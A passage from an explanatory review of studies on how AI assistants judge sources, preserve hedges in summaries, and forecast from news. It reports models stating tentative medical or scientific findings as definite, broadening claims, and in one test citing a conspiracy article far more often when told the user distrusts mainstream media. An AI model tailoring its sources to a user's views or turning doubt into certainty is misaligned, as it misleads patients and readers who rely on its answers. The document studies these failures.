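The researchers found a milder version of the gap when they inserted conflicting details into 413 pairs of real news articles, each with one article from Reuters and one from an unreliable site. Gemini could not determine whether Colin Powell had worn a yellow shirt or a pink one, although it described Reuters as more trustworthy than the other source. Most of Gemini's 24% failure rate on these articles came from "I don't know" answers, which the scoring counted as failures. Such answers don't make use of the better source, but they are safer than accepting the unreliable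 site's claim.

The first task matters most for speculation, because when search finds no informed page, the model has no better source, such as Britannica, to prefer. It has to recognise that its only source isn't good enough, which most of these models almost never did. The models date from 2024 and 2025, the pages were artificial, and the questions involved at most two relevant sources, so the rates may not apply to current assistants on the real web.

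In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) used real news outlets instead. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, told each model that a particular outlet had given a different number, and measured how far the model moved from its first answer. The 132 outlets had reliability scores on PC1, the scale used in the audit of Google's AI Overviews.

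The models barely distinguished between reliable and unreliable outlets. When two outlets made the same claim, the models moved further for the more reliable one 51% or 52% of the time. The size of the move had a correlation of 0.03 overall with the outlet's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. Newer and larger models were no better at this. GPT-5 scored 0.032, slightly above GPT-3.5 Turbo's 0.026.

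The test may be harsher than it looks. The researchers assigned true and false numbers to outlets at random, so a model that ignored the outlets' names lost no accuracy. No outlet had special access to most of the answers, such as Haiti's ratio of teachers to pupils in 1984. An outlet's reputation still matters a little for such statistics, since a careful newspaper is more likely to copy them correctly, but it matters less than for a story that depends on confidential sources.

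Ashkinaze and colleagues also had the models rate each outlet before answering. These ratings correlated moderately with the PC1 scores (0.41), and the models' moves correlated about as strongly with their own ratings (0.46). But the correlation between their moves and the outlets' actual reliability was only 0.089, both because the models misrated outlets and because they didn't consistently act on their ratings.

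### What newer models do

*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on whether models avoid bad sources. Hagar asked six models five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections and gave them ten fixed search results for each question. One of the ten advanced a false claim or a conspiracy theory. The models saw each result's title, web address and a short extract, and could open the page.

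The three OpenAI models, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Astra, never cited the misleading article in their 1,500 trials. When given no information about the user, Claude Opus 5.5 cited it in 24% of answers, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 26% and Claude Fable 5.1 in 6%. Part of the difference is that the OpenAI models cited about three pages per answer and the Claude models about seven. A model that picked three of the ten results at random would cite the article 30% of the time, and one that picked seven would cite it 70% of the time. All six models were much better than random selection at avoiding the article.

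An answer may cite a conspiracy theory to reject it, so a citation isn't necessarily an endorsement. The models may also have identified the claims as false rather than the sources as poor. A guess about a launch date is harder to identify as false.

Hagar also gave the models short notes about the user. A note that the user distrusted mainstream media and was developing a theory about election integrity raised Opus 5.5's rate from 24% to 54%. The changes for Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5.5 were not statistically significant. A note that the user liked a particular publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three citations. Models can therefore weigh the same source differently for different users.

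Every model in Hagar's test received the same search results. In *WildSEEK* (2026), models did their own searching, and the share of highly credible pages they retrieved also varied by model. GPT-5.4 had the highest share and Gemini 3.1 the lowest.

Some models give too much weight to a source's name. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on web searches for products, hotels and academic papers. It compared pairs of results in which only the better one met a requirement, counting only cases where the model chose one of the two. When the worse item came from a website the model favoured and the better one from a website it avoided, the typical model chose the worse item 68% of the time. With the websites reversed, the rate was 2%.

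Hiding the websites' names weakened these preferences, and putting a favoured name on an item made models choose it more often. Choosing a hotel differs from judging a factual claim, but *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) also reports that source preferences can completely override content, and that simple prompts often fail to correct them.

These results are compatible with Ashkinaze and colleagues' finding that models respond weakly to outlets' reliability. Familiar outlets aren't always reliable, so a model can respond strongly to a familiar name and still respond poorly to reliability. Song and colleagues also showed how training could create a preference for a particular source. They trained models on pairs of better and worse items, and when one website supplied the better item more often, the models learned to prefer that website. Balancing the pairs reduced an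 existing preference.

A source can also gain influence by sounding rigorous. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, showed six models a workplace discussion in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as the share of customers a company keeps. They measured one source's influence as follows:

influence = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (this source's figure − average of the other sources)

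If the others average 82%, an analyst says 49% and the model answers 60%, the analyst's influence is 22/33, or 0.67.

When the analyst gave only a figure, models mostly followed the other sources. When the analyst also gave a plausible description of a method and some statistics, the analyst became the most influential source. Giving the analyst more weight is reasonable if the statistics make sense, but in one version they were impossible. The analyst reported a percentage with a range of 0.06 points from a sample of 2,400, when about 3.5 would be normal. Across the three subjects tested, Claude Opus 4.5 gave the analyst an influence of 0.67 with impossible statistics and 0.68 with valid ones.

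Opus and GPT-5.4 both spotted the impossible range every time when they reviewed the claim alone. But impossible statistics in the discussions heavily influenced GPT-5.4, at 0.48 compared with 0.58 for valid ones. This differs from Wan and colleagues' finding that signs of rigour such as references had little influence, although the models and tasks were different.

Pradhan and Goley then gave the models a checklist of the flaws to look for. They describe the result as blanket scepticism, because models that came to trust the impossible statistics less also trusted valid ones less. That description seems too pessimistic for the two strongest models. The checklist cut Opus 4.5's score by 0.39 for impossible statistics and 0.18 for valid ones, and GPT-5.4's by 0.22 and 0.04. However, people searching the web don't know in advance which flaws to list.

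A writer who predicts a launch date from "supply-chain analysis" could benefit from the same weakness. The method may sound convincing even if the writer has never seen the manufacturer's schedule.

### Telling a model about its sources

Models rate sources imperfectly, so an obvious remedy is to give them ratings. Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, collected 611 fact-checked claims for which Google had returned conflicting pages. They took descriptions of the publishers from Media Bias/Fact Check, where available, and used them at different stages. The scores below, for two open models, run from 0 to 100. Each score averages a model's performance on true claims with its performance on false ones, because 80% of the claims were false and a model could get 80% right by rejecting every claim.

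| Use of source information | Llama 3.1 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 | 70.8 |
| Remove pages from unreliable sources | 66.3 | 71.0 |
| Add credibility to the ranking of passages | 62.8 | 67.8 |
| Put a description of the source beside each passage | 68.0 | 73.1 |

Giving the model descriptions of the sources while it wrote the answer helped most. Ranking sources by credibility did harm, and Ge and colleagues explain that a credible page may not contain the evidence that settles the claim. In the launch example, such a ranking could put a respected newspaper's general article about the company above a little-known reporter's interview with the head of its factory. Removing unreliable pages can also remove evidence of where a false claim came from.

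The gains were small. Asking Llama 3.1 to reason step by step, with no information about sources, raised its score to 68.5, slightly more than the descriptions did. *ConflictScore* (2026) reports a separate preliminary test in which having a model first assess the trustworthiness of its documents raised its score on a truthfulness benchmark from 85.03 to 85.19.

Better information about sources may help more. Ge and colleagues found no clear benefit from filling gaps in the expert ratings with descriptions generated by a language model. *MEDIAREF* (2026) presents a public collection of background checks on media sources, which could make descriptions easier to supply. But a background check describes a newspaper's reputation, and to judge the March claim, a model would need to know how the newspaper learned the date.

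Song and colleagues found that their models relied on a website's name partly to fill in missing details about an item, and that supplying those details reduced the reliance. This may also apply to factual claims, where the most useful missing detail is probably a line such as "according to a forum post" or "according to two people who have seen the schedule".

### The informed individual

Institutions can be wrong or have reasons to hide what they know, and the person who contradicts them may be the only one telling the truth. This is a serious objection to teaching models to trust institutions more, and Schuster and colleagues raise it about their own ranking. They write that lobbyists can capture institutions, and that members of marginalised groups are sometimes more credible than the institutional view that drowns them out. They also cite a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist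 J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*.

A leaked document is a good test of the objection. Suppose an employee posts the maker's real internal schedule on the forum, with a date in March, while the maker has publicly stated only that it hasn't announced a date. A model that ranks institutions above individuals would discard the post, although the employee has access and the maker has a commercial reason to stay silent. The two statements don't conflict, since a company can have a date that it hasn't announced.

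But most people who claim to have a leaked schedule probably don't. If one such poster in 20 is an insider who is right 90% of the time, and the rest are guessing and right half the time, a post raises the probability of March from 50% to only 52%. If the poster also correctly described an unannounced feature, which 90% of insiders but only 10% of guessers would get right, the chance that the poster is an insider rises from 5% to 32%, and the probability of March rises to 63%. A second such detail, if it is independent of the first, raises the chance that the poster is an insider to 81% and the probability of March to 82%.

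The objection shows that models shouldn't rank speakers by type, but not that they should treat all speakers equally. An unknown person can earn a great deal of trust by giving evidence that they have access to the information. Until someone confirms the document, the assistant can report that the maker has announced no date and that an unverified document on a forum gives a March date.

No experiment described here tested models on an authentic leak, but there is some reason to think they would handle one badly. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models accurately report the contents of documents. When documents written in an institutional style contained a conflicting claim, a Claude Sonnet model failed to report them as written about a third of the time. When it reasoned step by step, it reported them faithfully only about a tenth of the time, and often treated the document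 as a parody or a thought experiment. It also treated some correct but counterintuitive claims as suspect. A genuine leak can be both correct and counterintuitive, because leaks matter most when they contradict what people believe.

In the experiment by Schuster and colleagues, a second copy of a social media claim was enough to make models favor it over a government source. Repetition would have done the same for a hoax, so it is a poor way to get models to believe an informed individual.

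An outdated official page raises the opposite problem, because its author had access to the fact, but only at an earlier time. The old PayPal article that misled GPT-5.6 Luna is an example.

Suppose a company's official page named the right chief executive when it was published, and there is a 2% chance each month that the company replaces its chief executive. After 18 months, the page has about a 70% chance of still being right. A local reporter who is right 80% of the time and wrote about the appointment yesterday is then the better source, so a model that always defers to the official page would choose the less reliable one.

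To take a page's age into account, a model needs to know when the claim was made, not when the page was last updated. Ahdritz and Kleiman left outdated information for future work and expected it to be harder than spotting untrustworthy sources. An old official page still has the name and style of a reliable source, and its text may have been correct when it was written.

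## Whether a source's "may" survives into the answer

An assistant can find the right pages, ignore the copies and judge the sources sensibly, but still misstate what they say. For example, it can change "may ship in March", from the two hedged articles, to "ships in March". The fourth claim is that assistants often drop hedges in this way.

A certainty shift occurs when a claim sounds more or less certain in the answer than in the source. For example, an assistant that turned the maker's "we have not set a date" into "the maker does not appear to have set a date" would add doubt.

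### Two kinds of doubt

When an answer says that the device "may" ship in March, the doubt could come from the article's writer or from the model. The article might have been tentative, or it might have been definite and the model found another page that disagreed. A model can be highly confident that an article is tentative, so the two kinds of doubt are separate. Reproducing the article's doubt only requires careful copying, whereas expressing its own requires the model to estimate how likely it is to be wrong.

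Models can express their own doubt to some extent. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) grouped claims that two models made "as far as I know" by their hedge wording. When the Qwen model wrote that it was confident or certain, it was right 80% of the time. With "I believe" or "likely" it was right 42% of the time, and with "not sure" or "possibly", 28%. But 67% of its answers had no hedge word, and those were right 59% of the time, which made a bare statement a much weaker sign of accuracy than an explicit "I am confident".

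Hedge words are also an imperfect measure of a source's doubt. For *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications* (2021), Pei and Jurgens asked trained readers to rate how certain scientific findings sounded in abstracts and news stories. The number of hedge words in a sentence had a correlation of 0.55 with its rating, so it explained only about 30% of the variation in ratings. One of their examples, "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship", expresses strong doubt about the cause but contains no word from the standard list of hedges.

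Models' answers can also express doubt without words like "may" and "probably". *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) uses a prompt for collecting hedges that includes the answers "1964 is what comes to mind" and "August 2011 sounds familiar". A search for "may" and "probably" would miss both, but would wrongly count "customers may return the device within 30 days", where "may" expresses permission. Studies that look for particular words therefore measure something narrower than certainty.

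### Possible pneumonia

Medical notes are a good place to test whether models preserve hedges, because doctors choose them carefully. Dropping "possible" from "possible pneumonia" can lead straight to treatment instead of another scan. For *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) collected 1,200 documents, including discharge summaries and radiology and pathology reports. A program marked 9,184 claims, each with a medical finding and the words that indicate how sure the writer was. In "pulmonary embolism cannot be excluded", the finding is the embolism and the words indicating certainty are "cannot be excluded".

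The program sorted the cues into five levels, from the firmest commitment to the weakest:

1. The finding is definitely absent ("no evidence of").
2. It is probably present ("likely").
3. It is possibly present ("may represent").
4. Nobody can tell yet ("indeterminate").
5. The writer mentions it only as something to check ("rule out").

Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, then did two jobs with each document. They summarised it for the next clinician and rewrote it in plain language for the patient. Du and colleagues calculated first how many of the marked findings appeared in the output at all:

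retained = findings that appear in the output / findings marked in the source

The other four measures are shares of the retained findings. One is the share that kept the source's level of certainty, and another is the share that lost the cue entirely and became definite statements. The last two are the shares that shifted less, either towards certainty without reaching it or away from certainty.

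| Model and task | Findings retained | Same level | Stated as definite | Same level, with instruction | Stated as definite, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, for patients | 33% | 34% | 45% | 43% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, for clinicians | 55% | 43% | 42% | 63% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, for patients | 47% | 39% | 43% | 46% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, for clinicians | 50% | 46% | 38% | 63% | 24% |
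| gpt-oss-120b, for patients | 48% | 38% | 43% | 48% | 34% |
| gpt-oss-120b, for clinicians | 53% | 44% | 38% | 56% | 29% |

In runs without the instruction (the first three columns of figures), every model kept the original level of certainty for less than half of the findings it retained, and stated roughly two in five as definite. Smaller shifts towards certainty, such as from "possible" to "probable", affected 4% to 6% of findings, and shifts towards doubt affected only 1% to 2%.

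A standard automatic measure of whether two texts mean the same thing did not detect any of this, scoring the outputs at 82% or more in every condition.

The instruction told the models not to turn uncertain or hedged statements into definite ones, to use only information from the source, and to add nothing. The share of statements that kept their level of certainty rose by 7 to 19 percentage points, though the improvement can't be credited to the sentence about hedges alone. Patients, who are the least able to spot a missing "possible", still got the worse versions.

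The headline figures probably overstate how often a "possible" became a fact. Of the 9,184 marked claims, 3,233 are plain denials such as "no pneumonia", which aren't hedged, and Du and colleagues don't give separate results for each level. A friendly rewrite such as "the scan did not show pneumonia" contains none of the nine cues they list for absence, so if the scoring depended on that list, it could have counted an accurate sentence as having lost its cue. The four outcomes also account for only 84% to 93% of the retained findings, and the rest are unclassified.

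Some of the labels are wrong. Two of the researchers, both with medical backgrounds, checked 891 of them and found 82% correct. The list of cues puts "possible" and "could be" at both the third level and the fifth, so the program couldn't always determine which level the doctor meant. These problems make the exact percentages unreliable, but they cast less doubt on the effect of the instruction, because the same labels and scoring were used with and without it.

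### Recognising a hedge and dropping it anyway

Du and colleagues also gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 500 short extracts, 100 from each level, with definitions of the levels, and asked it to quote the cue and name the level. It named the right level 78% of the time. It was nearly perfect on denials and weakest on "possible", which is hard to separate from "probable". It made that distinction better when it saw several extracts together, but it put five of them in exactly the right order only 48% of the time.

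The model could usually recognise a hedge, but when it summarised without the instruction it kept the right level of certainty for only 46% of findings. Du and colleagues suggest that it prioritised brevity and fluency over keeping the hedge. The two results are only loosely comparable, because recognising a cue in one sentence is easier than keeping track of dozens in a long document, and the two tests used different mixes of claims. Better evidence for their explanation is that a few lines of instruction raised Gemini's figure from 46% to 63% without teaching it what "possible" means.

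Earlier experiments on source quality found much the same gap, in which models described fan fiction as unreliable and then used it. If a model can interpret a hedge correctly, the obvious remedy is to have it compare each sentence of its draft with the passage that supports it.

Such a checker would also make mistakes. In *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026) replaced the single question of whether an answer is faithful with narrower questions about matters such as accuracy and attribution. This raised a judge's average accuracy from 76.7% to 81.6% on answers written from retrieved pages in four languages, with faithful and unfaithful answers weighted equally. The improvement is useful, but the judge would still let many errors through, and the score covers every kind of unfaithfulness, not just lost hedges.

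### Newer models shift certainty in both directions

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, avoided lists of cues. They gave GPT-5.4-mini the source sentence and a model's version of it, without saying which was which, and asked which one expressed the main finding with more certainty. If *c* is how certain a text sounds, the quantity of interest is:

shift = *c*(rewritten text) − *c*(source text)

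The judge scored only the comparison within each pair, not *c* itself. It judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and contradictory verdicts counted as no shift. To check the judge, 129 people rated 240 of the pairs. They didn't agree very well, which is normal for this kind of rating, but the judge was closer to the consensus than the average person was (a rank correlation of 0.47 against 0.34).

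The table gives results for the largest model tested from each of three companies. The models rewrote single scientific findings as if for the New York Times and paraphrased single sentences from radiology reports.

| Model | News: more certain | News: less certain | Radiology: more certain | Radiology: less certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% | 16% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% | 17% | 10% |
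| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% | 16% | 3% |

These results are more mixed than those from the medical notes. Gemini made half of the scientific findings sound more certain, while GPT-5.4 weakened findings twice as often as it strengthened them. All three models left most radiology sentences alone, but they strengthened more than they weakened. Bigger models did not reliably do better than smaller ones from the same company.

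In Belem and colleagues' main experiment, four of the five smaller models strengthened 50% to 75% of the least certain scientific findings but weakened only 20% to 50% of the most certain ones. Tentative findings have more room to be strengthened than weakened, but that alone doesn't explain the imbalance, because the researchers compared equal numbers of findings from the two ends of the certainty scale.

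People do this too. Earlier research that Belem and colleagues cite found exaggeration in about 30% of scientific findings as they passed through the media. When they applied their own judge to real news stories about the same findings, it detected a shift in 24%, compared with 44% to 75% for the five smaller models. The journalists had other information and aims, so this isn't a controlled comparison. However, Pei and Jurgens found that news stories on average sounded less certain than the abstracts they reported.

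A model's own assessment of a claim does not seem to explain why it drops a "may". Belem and colleagues prompted models to assess each scientific finding, and found almost no relationship between those assessments and the direction or size of the shift in certainty (a correlation of about −0.1). Other possible explanations are the habits of science journalism that models learn from their training text, and later training that rewards decisive answers, but no one has tested either directly yet.

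Repeated paraphrasing can make a claim sound more certain. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased radiology sentences, 20% of the results sounded more certain than the original. After it paraphrased its own output four more times, 40% did. With scientific findings, nearly all the change came in the first paraphrase. If gadget sites use models to rewrite one another, a forum user's "maybe March" could easily become "March" before an assistant reads any of them. The assistant would then reproduce its source's certainty, so a check comparing the two would find no shift.

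Instructions to preserve certainty, keep the meaning and invent nothing together cut the share of news rewrites that changed the source's certainty from 64% to 42%, and the share of paraphrases that did so from 51% to 40%. The instruction to preserve certainty also brought the numbers of strengthened and weakened sentences roughly into balance, which the other two instructions hadn't done. But about 40% of the rewrites still changed the certainty. Balancing the errors improves the average over thousands of answers, but it doesn't much help someone who asks one question and gets an answer that has lost its "may".

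Rewrites of whole documents also tended to increase certainty. In summaries and other rewrites of 500 academic abstracts, 15% to 25% of matched claims changed in certainty, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. Belem and colleagues treat these figures as preliminary because people haven't checked the method that matches claims across documents.

### When the "may" survives but the claim grows

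A model can keep a hedge and still overstate what the source found. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the originals. They checked whether the summaries turned claims about a specific group into claims about people or things in general, changed the past tense to the present, or turned descriptions into recommendations. One trial, for example, found that two particular doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar in such patients.

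Many of the broadened claims still contained words such as "suggests" or "may", so counting hedges would not have identified them. The launch rumour could be broadened in a similar way. "Someone on a forum wrote that the device was due in March" and "the device may ship in March" are both tentative, but the second leaves out who said it and when.

The odds of a broad conclusion were about twice as high in the models' summaries as in the original abstracts. The Claude models were an exception, and their summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts. For full medical articles, the odds were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries that experts had written for medical readers. The models date from 2023 to early 2025. A present-tense conclusion can be justified, so the result is stronger evidence that the models made unrequested changes than that they made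 false statements.

Telling models not to introduce any inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion compared with a plain request for a summary. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that mentioning inaccuracy may prompt it. Instructions that named the hedges did better in the two 2026 studies. The studies measured different things in different models, but telling a model which feature of the text to keep seems to work better than telling it to be accurate.

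Adjusting the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, isn't a simple fix either. Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer broad conclusions at the lowest temperature, but Belem and colleagues found more shifts in certainty at that setting.

*Aligning Uncertainty* (Kolagar and Zarcone, 2024) is an early study of whether summaries keep a source's expressions of uncertainty. GPT-4 summarised 150 articles from an education website and a blog about habits, and labelled the expressions of uncertainty in both articles and summaries by type. Kolagar and Zarcone then matched each passage of a summary to the closest passage of the article. About 67% of the labels in the summaries had a match of the same type, and those matches amounted to 49% of the labels in the corresponding article passages, though a short summary is bound to leave some out. These figures are a rough first estimate,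 because GPT-4's labelling was only about 80% accurate on the two new articles that linguists checked after its corrections.

### Hedges that the model never sees

A hedge can also disappear before the model starts writing. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa, 2026) tested a model on transcripts of 74 long Japanese health videos, 64 of them misleading. The model classified each video as misleading or not, using either the full transcript or a shortened version.

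The model mistook 1 of the 64 misleading videos for a sound one when given full transcripts, 14 when given passages selected by a retrieval system, and 32 when given summaries. Retrieval significantly lowered the rate of hedges, entirely because it dropped conversational ones such as "maybe" and "I wonder". Formal hedges such as "probably" stayed at about the same rate. In the summaries, conversational hedges fell steeply and formal ones rose a little.

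Wake and colleagues think the summaries made misleading videos seem more authoritative by losing emotional and conversational language and using a greater share of institutional and technical terms. They reject the explanation that the summaries sounded more certain, because the summaries also lost words that express certainty. The study had only 10 reliable videos and relied on one researcher's labels, so it can't establish which change had this effect. Still, conversational hedges are the kind a forum user would write, and "maybe March, I wonder" is more obviously a guess than "March".

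Search by similarity of meaning can also fail to separate hedged claims from confident ones. Many systems turn each passage into a list of numbers and look for passages whose numbers resemble those of the query. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) measured how similar different wordings were to a confident statement that someone called Alice had administrator's clearance. A confident paraphrase scored 0.90. Versions with "probably", "might" and "reportedly" scored 0.91 or 0.92, so the hedges made no practical difference. A version ending "but never verified" scored 0.73, lower than a flat denial.

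A weak hedge doesn't help a retrieval system tell a guess from a fact, and a strong warning could push an honest page down the ranking. The information is still available at this stage, because a simple classifier could perfectly separate the hedged sentences from the confident ones using the same numbers, but a ranking by similarity doesn't use it. *Manufactured Confidence* also reports that hedges disappear when assistants condense past conversations into stored memories, and that this happens in more than one model.

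### Can several "possibles" make a "probable"?

Almost all of these tests compare one source with one rewrite. An assistant usually has several sources, and copying the hedge from one of them isn't always correct.

Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of pneumonia before any examination. A radiologist looks at an X-ray and writes "possible pneumonia", meaning about 30%. Another doctor, who hasn't seen the X-ray, listens to the patient's chest and also writes "possible pneumonia", again meaning 30%. Each examination has raised the odds from 1/9 to 3/7, a factor of about 3.86. If the two kinds of evidence are independent, the factors multiply:

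combined odds = 1/9 × 3.86 × 3.86 ≈ 1.65

That is a probability of 62%. A third independent finding of the same strength would raise it to 86%, and "probable pneumonia" would then be the right summary, although none of the doctors wrote it. If the second doctor had only copied the radiologist's note, the probability would still be 30%.

The starting probability matters as much as independence. If the patient had begun with a 50% chance of pneumonia, an examination that left it at 30% would be evidence against pneumonia, and two such independent examinations would bring it down to about 16%. The word "possible" looks the same in both cases. Combining hedges properly requires knowing roughly what probability each writer had in mind, what probability the writer would have given without the new evidence, and whether the evidence overlaps. Web pages seldom provide any of this.

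People guess from the wording how to combine two forecasts. Mislavsky and Gaertig's *Combining Probability Forecasts* found in eight studies that people who hear two advisers give a 60% chance tend to settle on 60%, but move towards "very likely" when both advisers say "likely". *Combining verbal forecasts* (2022) found the same effect in the other direction, with "rather unlikely" from two advisers becoming something closer to "quite unlikely". Neither habit is right in general. If the odds started even, two forecasts of 60% justify 69% when they rest on independent evidence and 60% when they rest on the same evidence, whether the advisers use words or numbers.

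An answer can therefore mislead even if it keeps every hedge. A reader told that three sites reported the device "may" ship in March may well conclude that it probably will. That would be reasonable if the sites had separate contacts, but not if they all relied on the same forum post, so the answer has to include the origin of the claims as well as the hedges.

Removing a hedge can also be right. If the maker has since announced a launch on 12 March, an assistant that still wrote "may" because two older articles did would be repeating doubt that no longer exists. The measures above would count the removal as a shift from those articles, and would also penalise a model that correctly inferred "probable" from several independent "possibles". They suit summaries of one document, but an answer drawn from many pages has to be judged by whether its certainty matches what the evidence as a whole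 supports.

Few tests apply that standard to hedged sources. The nearest is MedEvidence, from *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025). It gave 24 models the studies behind published medical reviews and compared their conclusions with the reviewers'. Even the best models disagreed with the reviewers in at least 37% of cases. The models had trouble with uncertain evidence and didn't become more sceptical when studies had design flaws. But a conclusion can be wrong for many reasons, so these results don't show whether the hedges were lost. A direct test would give a model several tentative reports of one claim, vary how many rest on the same evidence, and compare the certainty of its answer with a calculated figure.

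Even a model that calculated the figure correctly would still have to put it into words. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, simulated predictions and asked them to choose from seven phrases running from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models usually chose the same phrase when they saw the same prediction again, but they could give a likelier event a weaker phrase. They did considerably worse when they had to describe how uncertain the prediction itself was. Giving them the exact figures instead of raw samples didn't fix the problem. An assistant that has a number would often do better to give it.

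For the device, a good answer might read: "The maker has not set a date. The claim that it ships in March goes back to a forum post that gives no evidence, and several sites have repeated it. Two other articles say March is possible but give no basis for it." This answer keeps the word "possible", attributes it to the two articles, and doesn't count them among the seven copies. If the assistant hasn't traced the copies, it can write that several sites give March as the ship date without naming a source.

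Suppose the two articles did cite separate contacts. If all twelve months were equally likely beforehand, the chance of a March launch would start at about 8%. If one writer's "may" alone would raise it to 20%, two independent ones would raise it to 41%. The assistant could then give the claim a more prominent sentence, such as "Two articles, each citing its own contact, say that a March launch is possible." "Probable" would still be too strong, even before the assistant takes the maker's notice into account.

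## Rumours in forecasts, where the outcome shows who was right

Whether the device ships in March is a forecasting question, and such questions test the whole charge at once. The event hasn't happened when someone asks, so much of what has been published about it is speculation. News outlets have a reason to print it. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) explains that an outlet that waits for the facts may lose part of its audience to a competitor that appears to have an answer. A model that searches has to find the informed pages, discount copies, weigh sources and keep whatever doubt they express. Once the outcome is known, researchers can score the model's probability without deciding which pages deserved belief.

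A bad score doesn't show which of those steps went wrong, though. Asking for a probability also prompts a model to express doubt in a way that an ordinary question doesn't, so a model that forecasts well might still write "The device ships in March" when someone asks for a date.

### How the Brier score punishes false confidence

The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

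Brier score = (*p* − *y*)²

A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Researchers average the scores over many questions, and lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

If the evidence justifies a probability of *q*, a forecaster who says *p* should expect a score of *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The first term doesn't depend on the forecast, and the second is the penalty for sounding too sure or not sure enough.

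In the earlier example of six copies, the right forecast was 65%, with an expected score of 0.23, and the miscounted one was 97.6%, with an expected score of 0.33. Always saying 50% would have scored 0.25, so miscounting copies can leave a forecaster worse off than reading nothing.

### Rumour overweighting

Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, collected about 10,000 questions from three forecasting sites, covering January to July 2025. Filtering out questions such as "Daily coinflip" left 392, from which they sampled 25 in each of six categories. GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 answered each question yes or no and gave a confidence level, once from memory and once with up to ten news snippets from before the question was created.

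| Category | Four models, no news | Four models, with news | GPT-5, no news | GPT-5, with news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% | 56% | 60% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% | 52% | 56% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% | 64% | 72% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% | 84% | 84% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% | 68% | 68% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% | 52% | 56% |

The percentages are the share of correct answers, and those in the first two columns are averages over the four models. News improved accuracy in finance and sport, reduced it in technology and entertainment, and made almost no difference over all six categories. One question changes a model's score by 4 percentage points, so some of these differences could be chance. GPT-5 never did worse with news than without it.

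I would put less weight on the Brier scores in this study.

GPT-4.1 got 88% of the geopolitics questions right without news, yet its Brier score on them was 0.40, far worse than always answering 50%. The prompt called for an answer and a confidence without explaining which event the confidence referred to. Models that answered "no" with 85% confidence probably wrote 0.85, which was scored as an 85% chance of "yes".

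Karkar and Chopra use the term "rumour overweighting" for cases where a model anchors on unverified claims in news snippets and switches from a right answer to a wrong one. One question was whether tariffs on China would be above 150% by the end of June. Without news, a model answered no with a confidence of 0.85, citing precedent and political friction. Given headlines from late April and May suggesting that tariffs were "likely" to rise to 150%, it switched to yes with a confidence of 0.65. The rise didn't happen by the deadline, and a rise to 150% would not have put tariffs above 150% anyway.

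Repetition can also change how a model interprets a question. One model was asked whether MATS applications would open in March. Without news snippets, it interpreted MATS as an academic programme and correctly answered yes. It answered no when given snippets that were mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials.

### Real news that made small models worse

*The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) tested two small open models on 500 questions with known outcomes. The models were Qwen2.5-7B and Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B, which have 7 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They retrieved articles from a collection of 17.4 million, using only those a crawler had saved before the forecast date. Nobody had planted anything in these runs.

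| Forecaster | Brier score | Average forecast | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no retrieval | 0.159 | 33% | 0.707 |
| Qwen, with retrieval | 0.250 | 49% | 0.722 |
| Qwen, with retrieval, base-rate prompt and stricter filter | 0.184 | 39% | 0.744 |
| Hermes, no retrieval | 0.192 | 42% | 0.719 |
| Hermes, with retrieval | 0.226 | 48% | 0.750 |

The last column is the probability that a model gives a higher forecast to an event that happened than to one that didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. 15% of the events happened, and always forecasting that base rate would have scored 0.127. Retrieval worsened Qwen's score from 0.159 to 0.250, the same as always forecasting 50%.

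The average forecast rose with the number of retrieved articles, from 0.20 with none to 0.46 with three to five. Questions with several articles may differ in other ways from questions with none, so the rise from 33% to 49% on the same 500 questions is better evidence that the articles themselves raised the forecasts.

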